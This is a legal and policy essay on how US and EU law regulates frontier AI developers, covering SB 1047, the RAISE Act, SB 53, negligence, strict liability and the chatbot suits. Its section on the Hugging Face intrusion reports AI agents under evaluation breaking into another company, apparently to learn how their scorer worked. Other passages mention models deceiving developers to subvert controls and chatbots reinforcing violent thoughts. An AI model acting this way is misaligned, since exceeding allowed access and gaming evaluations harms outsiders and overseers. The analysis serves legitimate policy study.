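SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. It would have imposed more duties before they released the model or used it for anything beyond training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance. They would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable.

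The bill also banned releasing a model, or using it internally in the same ways, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million.

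This ban could have covered all seven kinds of decision. It applied to modified copies, and the bill counted adding tools and removing safeguards as modifications. It also applied for as long as the developer used the model or made it available, so a developer could have broken it by continuing to do either after learning of a danger.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was "deployed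 in high-risk environments", and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

The objection about basic functions is a fair criticism of the duties that began before training, because they applied to every covered model, but less so of the ban. A model that could only summarise emails would pose no unreasonable risk of mass casualties, so the developer could release it. A general-purpose model can still be dangerous even if most customers use it for email, and the developer decides whether it will also answer questions about pathogens.

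Legislators could have answered Newsom's objection about small models by extending the ban to models of any size. A developer whose model was incapable of critical harm could not have broken it, but every developer would have had to judge whether its model was capable of such harm. The error-cost example showed how expensive these judgments can be when most models are harmless.

### New York's ban and its removal

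New York's legislature revived the ban in the RAISE Act. The version that the New York State Senate published in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, but not training, evaluation or legal compliance. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

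The words "if doing so would create" make this ban narrower than SB 1047's. SB 1047's ban depended on the risk that the model would cause or enable harm, while New York's depended on the risk that deploying it would create. Under New York's text, a developer could have argued that its release added little risk because an equally capable model was already available. Each new release would make this argument easier for the next developer, even if the releases together made an attack much more likely. SB 1047 left less room for this argument because it disregarded harm from information only if people could easily find that information elsewhere without using a covered model.

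The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses the New York ban under the heading "Strict Liability". The label fits in one respect, because the ban made no exception for a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still misjudged the risk. It fits poorly in others, because a developer could break the ban without harming anyone, and because a court would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, which involves much the same weighing as a negligence case.

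The ban covered only harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention. An industry group, the AI Alliance Association, objected that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might be used for, but the ban did not require them to. The group also predicted that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports. The group had a better point about uncertainty, since no court had yet decided how much risk of such a disaster was reasonable.

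Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defends the ban as recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. If a model is dangerous but its documents are accurate, a requirement to publish those documents gives the state much less to enforce.

The amendments removed the ban. A bill introduced in January (New York State Assembly, 2026) replaced the original article with one close to California's and adopted California's narrower definition of "deploy", which excludes the developer's own use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendments also removed a protection for developers. Under the original Act, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the person's conduct was foreseeable as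 a "probable consequence" of those activities.

### Reports before release

California requires a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and New York will require one from January 1, 2027. Neither state directly bans a dangerous release, so a large developer could accurately report that its model posed a serious risk and release it the same day, if its own safety framework allowed it. Some proposals in Congress would let federal officials block a dangerous release.

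If the framework rules out releasing such a model, the release breaks the law. A large developer therefore writes its own ban and can weaken it later, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This lets companies update their precautions quickly, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure relax them just before a release.

It is unclear whether the duty to report on a modified model applies to pairs like Fable and Mythos, because removing the safeguards from a model already released may or may not create a "substantially modified version". For a large developer, the answer depends on its own framework.

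Under both laws, large developers must also review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines extensive use, which might depend on how long staff use the model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on its work. These developers must also send officials confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials do not receive the underlying test data.

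Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must prepare a detailed Model Report before placing a model on the market. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. Under the Code, changes that can require an update include access to more tools and greater inference compute. The Code also requires lighter evaluations throughout the model's life. But the signatory decides how much risk is acceptable, and it could define internal use as inherently low-risk.

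The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but its definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use. A developer that uses its model to write most of its software could describe that work as either research or ordinary operations.

| Law | Before release | Before the developer's own use | During testing |
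|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Assess the model, add safeguards, and do not release it at unreasonable risk | The same | "Reasonable evaluation" exempt from the ban, but the duties that begin before training still apply |
| RAISE, 2025 version | Write a safety protocol, add safeguards, and do not deploy at unreasonable risk | The same | Exempt |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | Publish a transparency report | Large developers review their assessments before "extensive" use | Large developers' frameworks still apply |
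| EU Code | Prepare a Model Report | Have a framework, but no Model Report | Framework and reporting of serious incidents apply |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' cyber abilities. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites press coverage of the case as an example of behaviour that would be criminal if a person did it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

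The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). A law that applied before the attack would have had to regulate OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation.

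If the agents used an unreleased frontier model, a duty triggered by release would not have applied before this evaluation, because running a test does not release the model. If they used a frontier model that OpenAI had already released, the company would have had to report on the version that customers used, which might reveal little about 1,200 agents in a test.

An internal-use trigger would have applied only if testing counted as use. The ban in New York's original Act exempted evaluation altogether. SB 1047's ban exempted only "reasonable evaluation", so California's Attorney General could have argued that a test that endangered other companies was unreasonable. But the Attorney General would also have had to show a risk of critical harm, which is far more serious than a break-in at one company. SB 53 might have required OpenAI to review its safeguards if running 1,200 agents counted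 as "extensive" internal use, which is uncertain.

Legislators have a good reason to exempt testing. Developers need to test a model on dangerous tasks to find out whether it is safe to release, and a ban on risky tests could prevent this. But that doesn't justify excusing developers from running the tests securely.

A firm-wide trigger would have applied before the evaluation began, however "use" was defined. This case partly tests such a trigger, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and OpenAI's revenue is far above the Act's $500 million threshold. OpenAI had to have a framework covering catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model would get around its oversight, but the intrusion still happened. The Act requires the framework to cover only catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply without addressing smaller attacks on outsiders.

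SB 1047's duties before training would also have applied, because they did not depend on release or use. They would have required OpenAI to have a written procedure for testing the model and to be able to shut it down. But being able to shut agents down helps only once the developer knows something is wrong, and OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

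A duty to act on warnings would have depended on what OpenAI knew between July 16 and July 20. News of an attack on another company is weak evidence of who was responsible, but a company that had been testing agents' cyber abilities that week could reasonably be expected to check its own records. A specific duty to check them might have led OpenAI to find the cause sooner.

The trigger that best fits this case is a decision to run a test in which a model could affect outsiders. The duty could require the developer to assess the danger to outsiders beforehand and to monitor the test closely enough to stop it. This duty would still be based on conduct and would apply equally to a small firm running the same test. The intrusion is therefore evidence against using release as the only trigger, but not against conduct-based duties in general.

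Reporting duties also vary in whether they would cover such an attack. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late changes to SB 53 narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, in the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts any loss of control of a frontier model. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

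### Small updates, dangers from training and hidden decisions

When a developer makes frequent small changes to a system, identifying a new deployment decision is as hard as identifying a new model. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to more tools. By March its capabilities may have changed a great deal, although the company considered each change too small to report. Internal systems are especially likely to change this way because no customers need a stable version.

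Part of the solution is to compare each version with the last one the company assessed. Suppose a model scores 10% on a test of hacking ability, each update adds 2 percentage points, and the law requires a new assessment after a rise of at least 5 points. Comparing each version only with the one before would never trigger a reassessment, even after ten updates had raised the score to 30%. Comparing it with the last assessed version would trigger one after the third, sixth and ninth updates. This method still requires a quick test after each update, and it misses changes that the test does not measure. A fixed schedule, such as California's quarterly summaries, provides a backstop.

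Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different problem, which is that some dangerous properties arise during training. A model might learn to deceive its developers before anyone has decided to deploy it, and they might not find out until much later. By the time a release duty begins, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and have a strong incentive to conclude that it is safe.

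A duty at deployment can still influence training, because a developer that expects to justify a release will keep better records and may abandon a risky method early. A check before release may also be soon enough for dangers that arise only when outsiders use the model. That check comes too late for dangers that arise during training, such as an agent using its tools to attack someone or a thief stealing partly trained weights. SB 1047 dealt with some of these by imposing duties before training. A legislature could also treat the start of a large training run as a decision with its own duties, though the run's compute would then determine who owed them, as with a model trigger.

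Regulators also have trouble detecting many of these decisions. Users, journalists and competitors notice a public release, but internal deployment may leave no outside trace. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. Federal officials could request code, data and model weights from a covered developer, but they would first have to know that the developer was covered. The bill bans deployment by developers that do not comply, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without violating the ban.

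If release brings expensive duties and internal use does not, developers have a reason to keep their strongest models in-house. They may want to do so anyway, because a model that speeds up their own research gives them an advantage they would lose by selling access to competitors.

Registration can help regulators find the companies, as New York's requirement for large developers will, but it does not identify the models they use. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants with immediate access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Similar access would let AI regulators see internal decisions, but it would put valuable trade secrets at risk. Regulators would also need a list of companies to inspect, so a conduct-based duty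 for internal use would probably need a status-based duty to support it.

### The cost of regulating customers' uses

Newsom's concern about high-risk environments could lead to use-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan use Texas's HB 1709 to show how expensive such regulation can be. The bill would have required developers, distributors and corporate users, except small businesses, to write risk management plans, as well as impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services or opportunities.

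The main difficulty was the word "decision". The bill's definition clearly covered a bank's use of AI to refuse a loan, but it also covered smaller decisions that lead to the final one. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. It might even have needed one for using a chatbot to help write the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan give these examples for a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would have faced the same problem.

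The bill would also have required customers to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might find difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some companies would have avoided AI, and others would have let only senior managers decide how to use it. They argue that this would slow economic growth, because the benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from many people trying it in different ways. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

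Many thousands of companies decide how to use a frontier model, but only a few developers decide whether to release one or weaken its safeguards, so a duty on deployment decisions would apply to far fewer parties. The developer is also better placed to deal with some dangers. For example, a model that has learned to deceive people might also deceive the customer, who could hardly detect the problem.

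But HB 1709's costs came partly from its wording. A law limited to final decisions about loans, jobs or insurance would have cost much less to comply with. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments could be reasonable for such decisions. A check before release would be a poor substitute, because the developer can't know which applicants each bank will turn down.

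## How negligence law ties responsibility to conduct

Even without the bans in SB 1047 and New York's original Act, a person injured by a careless release can sue the developer for negligence. The claim does not depend on a compute or revenue threshold, so it can succeed against Firm C or a company with a hundred times its research budget.

A negligence claimant must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. The details vary by state, but judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement's rules bind a court only once the court adopts them.

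### The five elements of a claim

Suppose Firm C offers its distilled model to the public without testing whether it helps criminals write malware. A criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, a ventilator stops, and a patient suffers brain damage.

Under section 7 of the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a *duty* to take reasonable care. C's release created such a risk. A judge can limit the duty for a whole class of cases on policy grounds, but only exceptionally. The duty falls on people and companies. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. The patient therefore has to trace the injury to something C did.

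*Breach* means that C took less care than a reasonable company in its position would have. The patient's lawyer will normally name a precaution that C omitted, such as a test of the model's hacking ability or a filter on requests for malicious code. Showing that C is rich, or that its model is powerful, does not prove a breach.

To prove *factual cause*, the patient must usually show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened if C had taken the precaution. C could reply that the criminal would have used another company's model instead. This defence gets stronger as more companies release similar models, even if every release was careless.

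*Proximate cause* limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. The patient's injury qualifies because a filter on malicious code is meant to prevent attacks on computer systems. If the model's output had instead led a user to eat a poisonous mushroom, the missing filter would not be grounds for liability.

The patient's brain injury is clearly *damage*. The hospital's lost income is a harder case, because US courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A cyberattack that closed a thousand shops for a week could cost far more than the patient's injury and still leave the shopkeepers without a negligence claim.

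### Harm that other people inflict

Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. A building manager who leaves a master key in the lobby may be liable to a tenant whom a burglar attacks. Similarly, the hacker's crime does not automatically excuse C.

Under Section 37, a person who did not create a risk generally has no duty to protect others from it, so a stranger who overhears a burglar's plans need not call the police. The main exceptions depend on relationships. Section 40 covers relationships with the person in danger, such as a school's with its pupils, an employer's with its workers, or a railway's with its passengers. Section 41 covers relationships with the person who poses the danger, such as a parent's with a young child or a mental-health professional's with a patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University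 of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to take steps to protect the victim.

These duties are status-based, because the school owes them simply because it is a school. Negligence law therefore contains both kinds of duty, although the general rule in section 7 is about conduct. But negligence law's status-based duties differ from those in SB 53. They depend on a relationship with particular people, and that relationship is the same in a school with 40 pupils as in a large one.

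AI developers are not on the Restatement's lists, but the lists are not exhaustive. A court could add the relationship between a chatbot company and its users on the ground that the company can read conversations and close accounts. The court would also have to consider the number of users. According to the petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose one user in ten million is planning an attack, and a detection system catches 90% of these attackers but wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000. The system would flag 63 attackers and about 7,000 innocent people. A duty to report every flag would overwhelm the police and expose thousands of private conversations.

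A duty to report only the cases that trained reviewers judge credible would be much less intrusive. However, a company could then avoid the duty by not hiring reviewers, just as a developer can avoid a capability trigger by not testing its model.

A company can also take on a legal duty voluntarily, much as Hart's climber takes on responsibility for the food by agreeing to look after it. Under sections 42 and 43, someone who undertakes to protect others must do so carefully if carelessness would increase the danger or if people rely on the protection. A developer that promises to monitor its model and alert the authorities may therefore owe more than one that promised nothing.

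### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

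Suppose a developer could delay a public release for further tests at a cost of $40 million, and the delay would cut the chance of a $100 billion loss from 0.002 to 0.001. The delay would prevent $100 million of expected harm (0.001 × $100 billion), so skipping it would be careless. If the developer instead offered the same model only to a few vetted customers, the delay might cut the chance of the loss by just 0.0001. It would then prevent $10 million of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

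The answer changes when the reduction in probability passes 0.0004, and nobody can measure probabilities that small for an event that has never happened. Even 50 releases without a catastrophe would show, at 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 6% per release. Experts would have to estimate the reduction from tests and from theories about how an attack might unfold, and their estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

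One response is to average the estimates. If 0.001 and 0.0001 seem equally likely, the average is 0.00055, and the delay prevents $55 million of expected harm. The developer should then delay, although there is a 50% chance that the delay isn't worth its cost. But averaging gives great weight to the highest estimate, so a claimant could win by finding one expert with an alarming estimate. The developer's expert would be just as motivated to find a low one.

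The uncertainty matters less for cheap precautions. A filter that cost $200,000 would be worth adding if it cut the chance of the $100 billion loss by two in a million. Claimants therefore have a stronger case if they identify a cheap precaution that the developer omitted than if they argue that it should have delayed the whole release. Juries hear about the likelihood and seriousness of the harm and the burden of avoiding it, and decide whether the developer behaved reasonably, usually without doing this calculation.

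### How size, expertise and custom affect the standard of care

A company's wealth does not appear in the Hand formula, but its number of users can change the result. If a filter costs $5 million to build and prevents one serious injury per million users, with each injury valued at $1 million, a company with 100 million users would prevent $100 million of expected harm and should build it, while a company with 10,000 users would prevent only $10,000 and need not. This reasoning depends on the number of people at risk, so it would not excuse a tiny company whose model could help someone start an epidemic.

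Under section 12 of the Restatement, a jury also considers any knowledge or skill the defendant has beyond what most people have. A developer whose biologists have warned that a model gives useful advice about pathogens must act as a reasonable company with that warning would. A company is also responsible for what it should have known, so failing to run an obvious test can itself be careless.

Courts also consider custom, meaning what other companies in the industry do. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tugs at the time did not carry them. Hand held the owner liable anyway, since a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary standards already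 have some legal force. A court could find a developer careless for ignoring a sensible standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even if no statute requires it and most developers ignore it too.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because a jury may treat a voluntary standard only as evidence, and following the standard does not prove that a developer was careful. Custom is also unusually easy to change in an industry with five to ten leading companies. If one developer starts testing every model for a certain danger and publishes the results, claimants can ask why its competitors did not.

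Ketan Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, wrote *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. They argue that existing tort law already exposes developers to substantial liability, especially those that fall short of the industry's leading safety practices. They also stress that the law is uncertain, because courts have had few chances to apply it to AI and states may reach different answers.

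In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi argues that negligence is better than rules that focus on the technology because it directs attention to whether the people who build and manage AI systems do so responsibly. This is the clearest case for a conduct-based duty, but it depends on some idea of what responsible conduct is. Software developers have no equivalent of the professional standards that courts use to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

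### The chatbot lawsuits

The leading cases concern chatbots and people who killed themselves or others. The complaints allege different careless acts.

| Suit | Act that the complaint calls careless | Main basis for a duty |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Releasing an app with humanlike characters to children without checking ages | Conduct |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Failing to block conversations about self-harm | Conduct |
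| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | Designing a chatbot that encouraged delusions, and not warning users | Conduct |
| Tumbler Ridge suits: design | Building a chatbot that reinforced violent thoughts | Conduct |
| Tumbler Ridge suits: reporting | Closing a dangerous user's account without telling the police | Special relationship, or conduct that increased the risk |

Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to artificial characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida largely refused to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. Garcia accepted that he had never been in their custody but argued, without citing authority, that the company's control over the app was enough. The court held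 that the defendants could owe a duty without such a relationship because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

The judge therefore based the duty on the decision to release, not on the size of the company or the model. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the release was careless. Garcia alleged that Google had refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, citing its safety policies. If true, this would be good evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

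In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman suggests that either early wins like this one may give claimants false hope or such suits may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". According to court filings from January 2026, the parties agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the release was careless.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it on requests for copyrighted material but not on discussions of self-harm. This is a strong argument for breach, because a company can probably extend a precaution it already uses elsewhere at little expense.

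OpenAI mainly disputes causation. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product. Under section 19, a user's misuse does not defeat a claim if reasonable safeguards should account for that kind of behaviour.

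In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with 11 similar suits and paused them all until a judge could take charge of the group. The Raines had opposed the move. The earlier petition to coordinate the suits criticised features of ChatGPT that the suits have in common, including its persistent memory and its tendency to flatter users. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years.

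*Lyons* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to pause the case because his mother's estate was suing separately in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that encouraging harm to others and encouraging self-harm are different questions. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty or breached it.

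The suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, come closer to testing section 41. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. The claimants allege that a safety team recommended contacting the police and that executives responsible for public relations overruled the team. OpenAI denies that those executives were involved, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

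The claimants allege that OpenAI was careless both in failing to report and in designing GPT-4o, which the complaint says "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" (NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026)). The design claim could make the reporting claim easier to establish. If ChatGPT increased the danger, OpenAI's own conduct created part of the risk and section 7 applies. If ChatGPT only recorded the thoughts of someone who was already dangerous, OpenAI is more like the stranger who overhears the burglar, and the claimants need to show a special relationship.

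OpenAI argues that *Tarasoff* does not apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says Van Rootselaar's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three by November 2025, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These claims bear on whether the attack was foreseeable and whether a report would have prevented it. They are a weaker answer to the alleged June 2025 recommendation, because the reviewers didn't need to know the target to think the threat credible.

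There were 41 of these suits by November 2026, including one by the government of British Columbia. OpenAI wants them tried in British Columbia, arguing that the province's interest outweighs California's (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear that request on December 17. On December 3 she ordered the release of most of the chats that OpenAI wanted to keep sealed (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026). She had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. If the cases move to Canada, a Canadian court may decide that question under its own law.

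OpenAI faces a similar claim in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended suits. Without an earlier internal flag like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, the claimants would have to rely more on the chatbot's design.

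### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product. The *Garcia* judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that Character.AI had argued software is not a tangible good. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases, describing ChatGPT as an online service.

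Even if the claimants win that argument, product liability for a bad design is not entirely strict. In many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which requires much the same weighing of costs and benefits as the Hand formula.

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) gives the main economic reason for going beyond negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider doing the activity less often. Suppose a release would earn a developer $30 million but cause $50 million of expected harm even with every reasonable precaution. A careful developer would go ahead under negligence, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $20 million and would cancel the release.

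Cancelling is the right decision only if the developer captures most of the benefit. If the release also gave users $40 million in value that they did not pay for, the total benefit would be $70 million, and strict liability would prevent a worthwhile release. Frontier models probably provide large benefits that developers cannot charge for, such as discoveries that other researchers build on. However, they probably also pose large risks to people who never use them, and the balance will differ from one release to another.

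In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most dangerous AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with explosives. Under section 20 of the Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. Few companies train frontier models, which favours Weil's position, but hundreds of millions of people use them. A court might also doubt that the risk is highly significant before a serious accident has occurred.

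Weil's proposal addresses a weakness in negligence law. If nobody knows how to make a type of model safe, a developer may take every reasonable precaution and still put the public in great danger. Choi's approach would hold that developer liable only if a reasonable company would not have gone ahead at all, and courts are reluctant to second-guess the decision to go ahead. Weil's proposal still ties liability to conduct, because a company is liable for carrying on a dangerous activity, regardless of its revenue.

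The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness.

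The directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer can remain liable for defects that appear after sale if they come from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply safety updates. But it can usually escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. For frontier AI, this defence may protect developers in the cases that worry Weil, although member states can restrict it.

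The directive does not compensate businesses for financial losses, and it exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate AI liability proposal in early 2025. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

### Proof, insolvency and losses too large to pay

Shavell's reasons for regulating before harm occurs, such as developers' limited assets, apply to strict liability as well as to negligence. Proving causation is also a problem under both. Suppose a police report about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have had a 30% chance of preventing the attack, which killed eight people. Reporting would have saved 2.4 lives in expectation, easily enough to justify it. But a claimant who had to show that a report would *probably* have prevented the attack would lose. If the chance were 51%, the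 same claimant could recover in full. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival after medical negligence, but courts have seldom extended that rule to other cases.

Carelessness is also hard to prove, because the company holds the evidence. Mukherjee and Chang worry that autonomous systems make this worse by obscuring the link between a human decision and the harm. They suggest that courts examine how the system pursued its goals and what safeguards its makers built in. That would help if the developer kept good records. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers benefit from keeping them, since good documentation can reduce a careful company's liability. A careless company has the opposite incentive, so a statute may have to require the records.

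Lawsuits do have one advantage over regulation here, which is that claimants can obtain messages and internal documents through the court that no regulator has asked for. The Tumbler Ridge litigation has already revealed far more about how OpenAI handled one dangerous user than SB 53 would have required it to publish.

A developer with $20 billion in assets could pay only a fifth of the $100 billion loss in the Hand formula example, so the $40 million delay would reduce its expected damages by at most 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million. Skipping the delay would make financial sense for the developer, even if any court would consider that careless.

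Weil proposes combining compulsory insurance with punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe that the developer could not pay for. The catastrophe adds $100 million of expected harm. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. The developer might be able to pay, but the award would be 1,000 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Calculating the award also depends on the same weak probability estimates as the Hand formula.

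US legislators accepted that nuclear operators could not pay for a major accident, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires them to carry insurance and caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. Nuclear operators are also regulated in detail before any accident, so the country does not rely on lawsuits to keep reactors safe. No system of compensation would work after an AI catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, because the courts, the insurers and many of the people entitled to sue might no longer exist.

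## How statutes change negligence liability

The Price-Anderson Act limits what nuclear operators pay after an accident. A statute can also change what an injured person has to prove, even if its drafters had only regulatory enforcement in mind. Breaking the statute may count as negligence in itself. Complying with it may be evidence of care, create a presumption of care that the claimant has to overcome, or bar the claim.

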